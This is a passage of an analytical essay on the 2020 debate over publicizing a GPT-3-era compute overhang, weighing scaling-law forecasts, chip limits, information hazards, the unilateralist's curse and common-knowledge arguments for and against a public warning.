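Kaplan's formulas suggest that this was less of a problem than it sounds. The ratio of the arithmetic for these comparisons to all the other arithmetic is roughly the length of the text in tokens divided by 12 times the width of the network. GPT-3's width is 12,288, so at 2,048 tokens the comparisons add only about 1.4% to the work. They would match the rest of the arithmetic only at about 147,000 tokens, the length of a fairly long novel. The comparisons also took up a lot of memory, but programmers found ways to avoid storing them all at once.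 By 2024 Google was offering a model that could read a million tokens. A limit to short passages also would not have prevented anyone from training a bigger model.

Jones used the GPT-3 paper's figure of 0.4 kilowatt-hours per 100 pages of output to estimate the cost of running a model. With hardware at about five times the cost of electricity, a dollar would buy 500 pages. A model 1,000 times larger would cost $2 a page, which Jones considered "still very cheap".

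That would be right for a model with 1,000 times the parameters, since the cost of writing a page depends mainly on parameter count. But by Jones's own square-root rule, 1,000 times the compute produces a model with only about 32 times the parameters, so a page would cost 6 cents. By Hoffmann's rule, the model would have about nine times the parameters, and a page would cost 2 cents.

But even a few cents a page can be too much. OpenAI charged $150 per million tokens of output for GPT-4.5, a very large model it released in February 2025. That is about 10 cents for a 700-token page, a twentieth of the price Jones considered cheap. GPT-4o cost a tenth as much, and *GPT-4.5*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, judges that the bigger model was not worth its running costs. Jones had compared the price of a page with the price of a human writer, but customers could compare it with the price of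 a smaller model that was nearly as good. One response is to train a smaller model on more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends, because the savings from running it can cover the cost of the extra training. Epoch AI mentions that Sardana and colleagues built an alternative to Hoffmann's law that accounts for running costs.

Running costs later rose for a different reason, as spending more on each answer became another way to improve a model's performance. OpenAI designed o1, released in 2024, to reason at length before answering. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* describes how o1's score on a mathematics competition rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the compute it used to answer.

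Jones worried that many companies would build similar models and drive the profit on each towards zero, since a trained model, unlike a drug, can't be patented. Jones still expected the work of replacing human-run systems to be enough of an incentive. Prices did fall very quickly, and OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, but investors kept paying for larger models.

### Lower loss and useful ability

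Even if the loss kept falling, a company would want to know what a 20% cut in it was worth. The most thorough argument that it might be worth little is nostalgebraist's (2021) *larger language models may disappoint you*. The post accepts most of the scaling hypothesis, including that a perfect text predictor would have a large share of all human abilities, but argues that getting close enough might take vastly more compute than a company could ever buy.

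Nostalgebraist questioned the enthusiasts' evidence that GPT-3 was clearly more capable than GPT-2. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, an older Google model some 500 times smaller, did after extra training on each task. Prompting was also a poor test of ability, because a bigger model may just be better at identifying the task the tester intends. When a researcher known as janus repeated OpenAI's translation tests, GPT-3's failures without examples were often not attempts at translation. GPT-3 could already translate French, so the examples mainly showed it which task to do.

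Nobody knew whether better tests might have shown that GPT-3 was much more capable than anyone realised, or that making it 500 times the size of BERT had added very little. But after reading tens of thousands of samples, nostalgebraist believed that scale mostly removes noise. On this view, a bigger model writes for longer before producing something absurd, such as a film summary in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up in a hospital wing, but it then fails just as badly. Nostalgebraist predicted that future models would be useful, but that they "won't be 'smart' in any way that GPT-3 is not".

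Some of the draft was already out of date when nostalgebraist published it in November 2021. An added note mentions early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of difficult tasks, in which some abilities appeared quite suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

In the comments, janus argued that removing noise could matter a great deal. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never finishes. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. The argument was new to nostalgebraist, who did not find it decisive. Writing a paragraph also takes many steps, but models had improved at it smoothly, perhaps because an odd word rarely ruins a paragraph.

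Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out the same idea as a formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the length of task it can finish half the time is:

number of steps ≈ ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a 693-step task. The gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show up on a test of short questions, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same reliability.

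They then tested this with a deliberately dull task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then gave it one word at a time and asked it to keep a running total of the numbers. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. This is good evidence that scale improves reliability, even when a small model has all the information it needs.

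The experiment also gave nostalgebraist some support. Even the best of these models, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models were more likely to make mistakes when their input included their own earlier ones, and letting them reason before answering fixed this, but making them bigger did not. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, couldn't manage four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

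METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has found the same pattern in more realistic work. It measures how long tasks take human experts and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this length has doubled about every seven months, on a trend that starts with GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The tasks are mostly tidy software problems, and models do worse on messier ones.

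So nostalgebraist seems to have been right about how much of the improvement arrives but wrong about how much it would be worth. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* similarly argues that apparently sudden new abilities are often gains in robustness. But developers made the models that finish long tasks bigger than GPT-3 and also trained them to reason and use tools, so their success can't show what a GPT-3 100 times larger could have done in 2021. A scaling law couldn't have settled that question in advance either. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes a literature in which some researchers find neat trends on practical tasks, while others find sudden jumps, or even that bigger models do worse.

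### Chips and networks

By Jones's estimate, GPT-3 took the equivalent of 500 V100 chips running for a year. A model with 1,000 times the compute would need 500,000. Jones wrote that networking 500 chips was one challenge and networking 500,000 was "another entirely", but didn't know enough about the subject to tell whether this was a serious limit. Engineers could probably design algorithms to get around it, but testing them might take longer than a few months.

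Kaplan found that, on the compute-efficient recipe, a training run with 1,000 times the compute needs only about 1.2 times as many successive updates to the model, so most of the extra work can be done in parallel. One of Jones's readers suggested that a company that couldn't connect enough chips for one giant model could train many smaller ones and combine their answers.

A 100-fold run needed a tenth as many chips, 50,000 V100s, and the industry was closer to that than Jones's comparison suggests. In May 2020 Microsoft announced it had built a machine with 10,000 graphics chips for OpenAI. On Jones's figures, a machine that size could do a 20-fold run in a year. In April 2021 engineers at Nvidia and its partners ran a trillion-parameter model across 3,072 of the newer A100 chips at 502 petaflop/s. At that speed a 100-fold run would take two years, or six months on about 12,000 chips if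 they ran as efficiently.

Keeping so many chips running was hard. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on as many as 16,384 of Nvidia's next generation of chips, something failed unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software and systems as GPT-4. But clusters kept growing. Elon Musk's xAI had one with 100,000 chips in 2024. In October 2025 Amazon announced one for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 of its own chips, spread over several sites, so it had taken five years to reach the number that worried Jones.

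Jones was also right that chips could run short. At $10,000 each, the V100s for a 100-fold run would have cost $500 million. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $1.14 billion in the quarter to April 2020, so three companies trying this at once would have needed more than a full quarter's sales. A larger shortage came in 2023, when demand for AI chips far exceeded supply. That September, the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, said the bottleneck was the final packaging step and would last about 18 months. By late 2025 memory was scarce too, and SK Hynix, one of the main suppliers, had already sold its production for 2026.

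These shortages came after companies had decided to spend, so they can't explain why nobody had done so earlier. In 2020 they would have delayed a 100-fold run, probably by a year or so, while a company waited for chips and learned to keep thousands of them working together. They would also have made it very hard for several companies to attempt such runs at the same time, which is what Jones feared. Kaplan's faulty recipe would have made the result less impressive. Sequence length, competition and running costs would not have delayed anyone.

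None of this explains the lack of smaller jumps. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues listed the largest models of the time that used all their parameters on every token. The one trained with the most compute, built by Microsoft and Nvidia, used less than three times as much as GPT-3.

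## The case for silence: belief as the missing ingredient

In 2020 large technology companies had the money to build a much larger model than GPT-3, and technical problems would probably have delayed it by a year or so. If Jones was right, these companies mainly lacked the belief that such a model was worth building, and a persuasive post might convince them.

### Branwen's account of the labs

One of Jones's readers asked why Google hadn't already trained a model this big, given that it had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and its people weren't stupid. Perhaps large jumps in scale caused technical problems, or perhaps Google had trained such a model and kept quiet, as a company close to a very powerful AI might well do.

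Gwern Branwen replied in a long comment that Google and DeepMind had no such model because they did not believe in the scaling hypothesis the way OpenAI's leading researchers did. In Branwen's view, Google Brain, Google's in-house AI laboratory, was too practical for expensive speculation and would build a very large model mainly if it expected to use it in something like Google Translate. DeepMind had spent a decade working through the brain piece by piece and might need another decade or two, but it had Google's money and saw no reason to hurry.

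OpenAI had neither DeepMind's funding nor its staff, so it could not win by DeepMind's methods. Instead it bet, as a startup would, that it was right about something its rivals rejected. If it was right, each success would help raise the money for a bigger model. If it was wrong, it would lose to its rivals, as it would have without the bet.

Branwen thought rivals could copy OpenAI fairly easily, since the computing cost little compared with Waymo or a large physics experiment. But he thought they lacked "the courage of their convictions". He expected most researchers to respond to GPT-3 by tweeting that scaling was a dead end, rather than admit that their own hard work had been one.

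Much of the comment went into *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where Branwen calls the limiting factor "less hardware than human". The essay also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on why neural networks took so long to catch on. He said researchers already had the ideas but needed data and computing power, and then the conviction that putting these together would work.

This outsider's account can't establish what anyone at Google privately thought, but it fits some of what Google did in public. Google Brain took about half a year to build T5, which was roughly eight times the size of GPT-2, and concluded that size mattered, but it did not follow T5 with a model on the scale of GPT-3. Rethink Priorities later took a similar view, that DeepMind and Google seemed to have lacked insight into scaling more than they lacked resources.

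A more mundane explanation is that Google had no use for GPT-3. One commenter couldn't think what the company would do with it. Branwen suggested search and advertising, where a model that summarised web pages and adverts better "ought to be worth billions". But a good essay might change a company's mind whether it doesn't believe in the technology or just hasn't seen a use for it.

### From an argument to a training run

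An essay can cause the jump Jones feared only after several steps, any of which can fail. An executive has to come across the argument, find it persuasive and get the money approved. Engineers then have to build the model, and it has to be far more capable than GPT-3.

The essay might never reach the right person. Jones's post was popular on Hacker News, a site for programmers. The physicist Michael Nielsen shared Branwen's comment on Twitter, where it had 126 likes when someone in the thread checked. The audience was small, but it probably included people who worked at the companies concerned.

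An executive who read the argument might still be unmoved. Nine months later, Jones admitted to having assumed that a "massive update" after GPT-3 was a fairly typical reaction, when it was an outlier. Jones knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety, even among the people most likely to do so.

An executive who agreed with the argument would also need a budget. In 2021, Jones still believed that companies could afford far larger projects, but wrote that persuading the people who controlled the money was "apparently much harder than I thought", and added, "I am not unhappy about this."

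The last two steps depend on chips, networks and how well scaling works, and no essay can change those. Silence can therefore make a difference only if the essay would have changed an executive's mind or helped to win the budget. Put as a rough formula:

added chance of a jump = chance an executive reads the essay × extra chance that the executive then backs and funds the run × chance the run works × chance the model is far more capable

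Suppose, for illustration, that the essay has a 50% chance of reaching a suitable executive and, if it does, raises the chance of funding by two percentage points. Suppose also that the run has a 70% chance of working and the resulting model a 50% chance of being a great leap. The essay then raises the chance of a great leap by about 0.35 percentage points, or roughly one in 300. Someone who expected the leap to go only slightly badly would ignore a risk that small, but if they thought it might be a catastrophe for everyone, they could reasonably decide not to publish.

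The second term is also easy to overestimate, because it counts only executives who would not have come round without the essay.

### Attention hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues ways in which true information can lead to harm. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard. The bare idea of using fission to make a bomb is an idea hazard, because it may be enough for a capable physicist to work out the details. Repeating something already public can also be dangerous. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, which arises when someone draws attention to a particularly potent idea, even though the idea is already "known".

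Bostrom's example is an adversary who wants to do damage and has countless ways to do it. Searching through them all would take a lot of work. If the defenders keep worrying aloud about viruses, they do much of that work for him.

Jones's post fits this quite well. It contained no secrets, since OpenAI had published GPT-3's size and training compute, technology companies report their research spending, and the rest is multiplication. But a large company has hundreds of things it could spend a billion dollars on, and Jones picked out one, gave a price and explained why it might be the most important technology in the world. Companies like Google were not adversaries in Bostrom's sense, but a company that only wanted to make money could still cause what Jones feared, a sudden jump in AI capabilities that the world was unprepared for.

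Bostrom's definition covers only true information. If Jones was wrong, and models would barely improve beyond GPT-3, a company that believed the post would waste a billion dollars and mostly hurt its own shareholders. The case for silence is strongest if the argument is correct, so, oddly, better evidence for it was also a stronger reason to keep it quiet.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because people assume that a secret must be valuable. When Margaret Thatcher tried to ban Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considers rather dull, it became a bestseller. Not writing a post carries little of this risk, though publicly asking other people to stop discussing one carries more. Bostrom doesn't try to estimate how common such harms are or how they compare with the benefits of information, so the concept of an attention hazard can't settle whether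 Jones should have published.

### "Essentially a persuasive essay"

After one reader promised to share Branwen's comment on Reddit and Hacker News, another doubted that it should get a lot of attention, arguing that OpenAI was more altruistic than a typical AI research group and that Branwen had written "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them".

This complaint applies more to Branwen's comment than to Jones's calculations of what companies could afford. Branwen told executives that a much smaller rival was beating them, that they could copy it cheaply, and that only their own stubbornness was stopping them, all of which was likely to provoke a proud research director.

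The objection also depends on the world being safer with OpenAI in front, which was far from obvious. OpenAI had safety in mind, but it had also taken a billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019 and was starting to sell access to its models. Readers who trusted OpenAI no more than Google had less reason to mind a challenge to OpenAI's lead, though they might still have worried that competition would speed everyone up.

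Someone replied that a technology executive could easily think, "why has our competitor got this and we haven't?" The leaders of Google Brain and DeepMind were surely already arguing about it. The bigger puzzle was why OpenAI had released its API, which was much more compelling evidence than any comment. Perhaps OpenAI hadn't expected developers to take to it so quickly, or perhaps it wanted to show investors how it would make money before asking them for the $10 billion it would need to keep up with Google.

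The point about the API is strong, because an executive could ask GPT-3 to write some code and watch it happen, whereas Jones was asking readers to trust a trend line. The API demonstrated only the existing model, and to justify a much bigger one, somebody also had to estimate what it would cost and how much better it would be. But OpenAI had published the figures needed for those estimates, and Google had plenty of employees who could scale them up by a factor of 100.

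The original objector wasn't convinced, because having a thought is very different from acting on it, and "it takes a lot to turn the ship." At any time in the previous 15 years, a carmaker could have thought that electric cars were the future and that it should start making them, yet the traditional carmakers had been very slow to switch. Another commenter agreed that hardly anyone had doubted where cars were heading, but the change always seemed far enough away that a small research programme would do for now.

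AI research had its own example in 2017, three years before GPT-3, when researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published an early paper on scaling. Anyone could read the finding, but nobody, including Baidu, rushed to spend a fortune acting on it.

This makes the objection harder to dismiss, but it also makes the essay look less dangerous. If companies can know something for years and do nothing, as carmakers did despite many essays about electric cars, another essay may not change that. The most realistic danger is probably that the essay helps someone inside a company who already believes in scaling but has been losing the argument. Forwarding an essay like Branwen's to the boss might well help that person win a budget, though nobody in the thread gave an example of this happening.

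### How OpenAI kept quiet

OpenAI had faced the same choice before Jones did, with much better evidence. Silence had some precedent. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, decided to publish less of its research, largely to avoid setting off advances in AI capabilities.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, conducted between 2019 and 2021. An OpenAI staff member, called Cameron in the thesis, said that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out". OpenAI delayed the paper because of concerns about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the wide range of mental abilities that humans have. Cameron did not think the delay achieved much, since it lasted only months. It was also nerve-racking, because another laboratory might publish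 first.

Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities estimated the delay at about four months. Cottier guessed that OpenAI finished training the model in October 2019, seven months before the paper appeared, and that testing it and writing it up needed about three months. Both figures are rough, but the training date is at least consistent with Cameron's recollection that OpenAI had an internal service for using its large models by early January 2020.

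OpenAI also tried to make the paper boring. Cameron described the aim as "just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and interdisciplinary analysis. The paper discussed the model's weaknesses at length and gave little prominence to samples of GPT-3's writing, which would have been the easiest way for outsiders to see what it could do. OpenAI published a blog post about GPT-2 but not about GPT-3, and the authors just announced the paper on Twitter. They were trying to reduce what Bostrom calls an evocation hazard, a risk that comes from how information is presented, because a vivid description can stir people in a way that the same facts in dry prose do not.

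For a few weeks this seems to have worked. But other people at OpenAI were turning GPT-3 into a product, and they needed potential customers to hear about it. Early users of the API began to post their results, and Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. The rate rose from almost nothing to about 900 every three hours. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19–25 July, nearly two months after the paper came out. The most popular tweets were demonstrations of GPT-3 writing working software.

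Jones's post appeared a few days later. OpenAI's own product had already given large language models their largest burst of publicity ever, and any attention the post drew to them added to that.

OpenAI's dull, restrained announcement of GPT-3 had another unintended effect. It helped prompt one of the most vivid and widely read arguments for scaling, Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Branwen remarks that the announcement seemed to have gone almost unnoticed, and gives this as a reason for discussing it in more depth than usual. Branwen also says that benchmark graphs give a poor feel for GPT-3 and urges readers to read the samples.

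### The model or the paper

OpenAI kept tight control of GPT-3 itself. Customers could use it only through the API, so OpenAI could watch what they did with it and cut them off. Anyone who wanted their own copy had to train a similar model. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that tried, had reached only 20 billion parameters by February 2022, about a ninth of GPT-3's size, after long waits for enough chips.

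Some of the people Shevlane spoke to thought OpenAI had guarded the wrong thing. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, said that before GPT-3 most researchers considered scaling silly, and that this had usefully slowed progress. Leahy said "OpenAI just torched all of that" and called it potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. Leahy thought the GPT-3 paper had done 99.9% of the damage.

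EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives a slightly lower figure, attributing more than 99% of the harm to the GPT-3 paper, and explains that the paper showed how simple such a model was to build: "The only secret was that it was possible." Neither percentage is a measurement, and EleutherAI had an interest in concluding that the paper had already done nearly all the harm, since that would justify releasing its own copy.

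Still, the reasoning holds up well for a spending overhang. Keeping the model private holds back people who lack the money to train one, but it does little to stop Google, which could train its own as soon as it wanted to. If rich companies lacked only belief, the paper gave it to them, and keeping the model private could not undo that. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after the paper, whereas it took 23 months for an equally good model to become openly available. The paper doesn't fully explain DeepMind's speed, because some DeepMind researchers had started scaling up language models earlier.

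The remark about the only secret comes from the history of the atomic bomb. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that scientists are about halfway to an answer once they know that one exists. The comparison is slightly misleading for Jones's purposes, because Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, while GPT-3 proved only that a model of its own size would. That a model 100 times larger would work was still a forecast. Anyone who paid for one would have been relying on scaling laws that came with a warning that they might soon break down.

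OpenAI delayed its papers on scaling laws too. Robin, another of Shevlane's interviewees from OpenAI, said staff had considered whether such papers might encourage companies and governments to buy more computing power and race each other. But the papers could also make deep learning more scientific, which might help with safety. Robin found arguments at this level of abstraction very hard to settle, even with earlier papers as a guide, and noted that the authors also had their careers to think of.

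### The unilateralist's curse

All this caution depended on nobody else speaking. Suppose ten well-meaning people have each spotted the overhang, and it really would be better to keep quiet. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, and they decide independently. Nine out of ten would be expected to say nothing. But the idea gets out if even one of them publishes:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, even if they all have the common good at heart. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The person who acts tends to be the one who most underestimates the harm. They propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting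 alone when others who could have done the same have held back.

The unilateralist's curse describes what happened to OpenAI's dull GPT-3 paper fairly well. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" played down what the model could do, but Branwen, who had no obligation to OpenAI, emphasized it. The curse is an even better description of OpenAI's own decision to try to show that scaling worked. Many laboratories could have tried this and most did not, but one was enough to end the general disbelief that Leahy valued. The same applies to the jump Jones feared, because a single company could close the overhang for everybody.

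For Jones, though, the curse is a weaker argument for silence than it first appears. In the example above, if one person who was about to publish decides not to, there is still a 61% chance that one of the other nine will. The more people who can have an idea, the less any one person's silence matters. Jones's argument needed only public figures and some arithmetic, so a great many people could have made it. But before May 2020, hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew how well GPT-3 worked, so four months of silence from OpenAI probably achieved more than the same silence from Jones would have.

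People can also misuse the idea. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from doing something. If everyone who notices a danger waits for the others to agree before mentioning it, it may go unmentioned for a very long time. A writer in Jones's position can get most of the benefit of the principle by showing a draft to a few people who are likely to object.

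### Whether the ship had sailed

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, considered the risk before adding Jones's post to the site's recommended reading. After talking to several people, Habryka decided that the post added little danger. Quite a few people in machine learning already held the same view, and if Jones had not written it up, the next person to do so would probably have said less about safety. The promotion would mostly reach readers who cared about safety, and Hacker News readers had already found the post. Habryka also thought that open discussion would help people coordinate.

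The first of these reasons slightly complicates Jones's argument. If many researchers already believed in the overhang, belief was missing among the people who approved budgets rather than across the whole field. That matches what Jones wrote nine months later about the difficulty of persuading them. It also makes a forum post look even less likely to have mattered, since those people are not LessWrong's usual readers.

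In 2021 Leo Gao, a researcher at EleutherAI, wondered whether to discuss scaling laws at all in an essay on making large language models safe, but concluded that "that ship sailed the moment the GPT-3 paper went live". Gao argued that developers were already competing to build models with more parameters, and that another essay would not noticeably increase their interest in scale. As evidence, Gao listed six large models or model families from American, Chinese and South Korean organisations.

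Bostrom had warned against assuming that an idea can do no further harm once it is public. Gao makes a more careful claim about how much one more essay would add when the same point was already evident from a famous paper, a commercial product and several competing models. Such an essay would surely add very little.

Gao's list is weaker evidence that the GPT-3 paper had started the race. Two of the entries, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out before GPT-3. Another, Google's Switch Transformer, used only a small fraction of its huge number of parameters on each token, so it needed far less computing than its size suggests. Nine months after Jones's post, another reader pointed out that nobody had announced a project with close to 100 times GPT-3's training compute. Developers had heard about scale by then, but they weren't spending the sort of money Jones had in mind.

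### The opposite forecast

Branwen agreed with Jones that belief was the missing ingredient but drew the opposite conclusion. Jones expected GPT-3 to persuade Google and Facebook within months. Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that few organisations were likely to change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". The hypothesis was deeply unpopular, and its supporters could hardly prove it without first building the models. Three months after GPT-3, Branwen challenged readers to name even one new model that used all its parameters on every token and was as large as Turing-NLG, which was a tenth of GPT-3's size.

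China was the main uncertainty. Branwen saw more interest in AGI there and less of the reflexive hostility to scaling, but suspected that easy money for surveillance and online shopping was drawing researchers away from AGI.

Silence would have achieved little under either forecast. If Branwen was right, executives who had seen GPT-3 and dismissed it were not going to change their minds because of a blog post. If Jones was right, executives were already changing their minds because of GPT-3, and a post could at most have sped that up. Silence would have mattered most if an executive was still undecided after seeing GPT-3 and an essay could have persuaded them. There may have been a few such executives, and it would have taken only one with a large enough budget, but neither Jones nor Branwen described many of them.

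For nearly two years Branwen's forecast did better. Developers built larger models, but none came close to the jump Jones had described. Then the doubters changed their minds. In 2022 Branwen wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had both moved enormously towards scaling after a long run of results supporting it. In October 2025 an editor added a note to the original essay, answering "Roughly, yes" to its question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which people spoke casually of models 100 times the size, trained on 100 times the data.

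## The case for public warning

If Jones was right about the overhang and nobody had written about it, safety researchers and governments would have found out only when some company closed it. Oliver Habryka had to weigh this against the risk of publicity when he decided to promote Jones's post on LessWrong.

### Habryka's reasons

Habryka mostly argued that promoting the post would add little danger. His one positive reason for promoting it was coordination, since he thought a good summary of the arguments could create "some kind of common knowledge".

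The reasons for expecting promotion to do little harm also suggest that it would do little good. If researchers already agreed with Jones, they didn't need to be told, and if the post had already spread, promoting it on LessWrong added few readers. LessWrong's audience does strengthen the case for promotion, since a post that mainly reaches people worried about AI helps them more than it helps Google. But those readers were probably also the people who least needed a warning.

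Habryka also credited Jones with emphasising safety more than most such writers. This was generous, because although Jones expressed worry and hoped that progress would slow if the next models disappointed, he did not explain how a larger model might cause harm or suggest how anyone should prepare. In a sentence that could almost pass for business advice, Jones wrote that to justify the spending, executives only had to "stop thinking of natural language processing as cutesy blue-sky research".

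Repeating something that many people could already have worked out can also be dangerous, which is what Bostrom means by attention hazards. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, mentions the poisoning of Tylenol capsules in its summaries of writing on information hazards. People could have poisoned capsules for years, but cases came all at once after the idea got publicity.

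### What a public post adds

If everybody already agreed with Jones, the only reason left for a public warning is coordination, because people who share a belief may not know that they share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* entry credits David Hume with perhaps the first explicit account of why this matters, his 1740 argument that people can coordinate only if they all know what behaviour to expect from one another.

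*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of an apartment building whose residents each peer through a crack in the curtains and see someone vandalising the courtyard. Every resident knows what happened, but none knows that the others do. If they had all been standing in the courtyard, they would have had common knowledge. Each would know what happened, know that the others knew, know that the others knew that, and so on without end.

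Nobody can hold an endless series of beliefs in mind, so De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people treat a public event as a shortcut. Participants read stories about two characters, such as neighbours who see a car crash, and rated how confident they were about what each character knew. When the neighbours saw the crash together, participants were 87.7% confident that the characters knew about it and 72.5% confident about beliefs nested six deep ("she knows that he knows that she knows..."). For this public event, 63.3% said that beliefs of any depth would be justified, compared with 23.3% when one neighbour had learned of the crash without the other finding out.

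In early 2022, one of Jones's readers described a situation rather like the apartment building. The reader commented that many engineers who trained models with more than 10 billion parameters, including one who owned the company, seemed to expect AGI within five to ten years, but that few people were writing about this. The commenter asked those with "really short timelines" to post more, "assuming common knowledge of short timelines is a good thing".

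The assumption is most plausible for an overhang if some laboratories would hold off on a huge training run as long as the others did too. Such a laboratory has to guess what its rivals will do, and a private suspicion that they are also worried is a weak basis for that guess.

### How much certainty coordination needs

In *Contra Common Knowledge*, Abram Demski concludes that common knowledge never occurs in the real world. The strict definition allows no doubt, so common knowledge fails if even one person is slightly unsure whether everybody knows. Demski starts with LessWrong's recommended posts, which people often say create common knowledge, although many readers miss any given post.

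He thinks a weaker version is often good enough, in which each person believes with some probability p that the message got through, believes with the same probability that the others believe it, and so on. Suppose, as in one of his examples, that two friends gain 1 point each from meeting at the right restaurant, lose 2 by going there alone and get 0 by staying at home. Going is worthwhile if

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 > 0

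which means p has to be above two-thirds. A laboratory deciding whether to delay a giant model would probably face a worse penalty for acting alone. If waiting alone costs nine times as much as waiting together gains, the laboratory has to be 90% sure of its rivals. One widely read post is unlikely to provide that much confidence, though it gives the laboratories something to refer to when they talk.

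Demski also gives an example in which common knowledge does harm. Two players each name an amount between $0 and $100. Both receive the lower of the two amounts, and whoever named it gets $10 extra, unless they tie. Each player wants to name slightly less than the other. If both are perfectly rational, and this is common knowledge, they both name $0. Real people usually do much better, perhaps because they aren't sure how low the other player will go.

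Companies choosing when to start a giant training run might be playing a similar game. Each might prefer that everyone wait three years, but still want to start a month before its rivals. If they all learn that they all see the same prize, they start sooner. De Freitas and colleagues mention bubbles, bank runs and panic buying as cases in which people's reasoning about one another goes wrong, and a race to build larger models could be another. Common knowledge of an overhang therefore helps companies hold back only if they also learn that their rivals think the jump is dangerous and would rather avoid it. Jones's post gave them much better evidence about the prize than about their rivals' views of the danger.

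### Warning before the jump

People usually cope with danger without a formal warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI. In his account, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. Without one, people in a room filling with smoke all try to look calm while checking how the others react. Katja Grace (2021) restates his claim in terms of common knowledge, saying that no event will make the danger so clear that everyone knows everyone else accepts alarm as reasonable.

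Grace replies that people seldom wait for such a moment, and instead respond gradually as evidence builds up, discussion grows and a few brave people warn of the problem early. This seems right about most risks, but an overhang is dangerous because the evidence might not build up gradually. If a company went from GPT-3 to a model 100 times larger within months, the decisive evidence and the danger would arrive together, and people would have to rely almost entirely on early warnings.

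Demski thinks people coordinate mostly because they have dealt with each other before and can predict what the others will do. Laboratories that release a slightly larger model every few months gain this kind of experience with each other. A single jump to a much larger model would give them none, so they would have to rely on what they had told each other beforehand.

### Who could have used a warning in 2020

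Safety researchers had the most obvious use for a public warning. One commenter on Jones's post complained that much safety work looked as if it would "help make a hypothetical kind of AI safe". If larger versions of GPT-3 were coming soon, researchers could have studied GPT-3 itself, looked for ways to test its abilities and tried to train it to follow instructions reliably.

TurnTrout, another LessWrong writer, pointed out that a researcher who changed direction might be only 0.6 times as productive for a long time and would find few ready-made projects to join. As a rough illustration, suppose work on GPT-like systems is useful only if advanced AI grows out of them, and the researcher's old work is useful only if it doesn't. If the two are otherwise equally valuable, and p is the probability the researcher assigns to advanced AI growing out of GPT-like systems, switching is better when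 0.6 × p > 1 − p, or when p is above 62.5%. Jones's post could have raised somebody's estimate above that threshold, but someone who had started at 20% would have needed much more evidence.

Funders could have paid for that lost time, or for tools that many researchers would share. One commenter noted that almost every plan for aligning AI involves predicting human preferences, but could find only two datasets for doing it. A third came out around then. But money can also draw the wrong people into a field. Another commenter compared early AI safety with nanotechnology, where established academics pushed out the field's founder, Eric Drexler, and spent the federal money on ordinary materials science.

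Governments could have asked companies to tell them before starting any very large training run. Such runs would have been fairly easy to monitor, because few companies could afford one and each would need tens of thousands of chips, mostly from Nvidia. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, about 320 times GPT-3's training compute and well within the range Jones had described three years earlier. Governments seldom write such rules in a few months, so they would have benefited most if the warning was right about the jump but predicted it too early.

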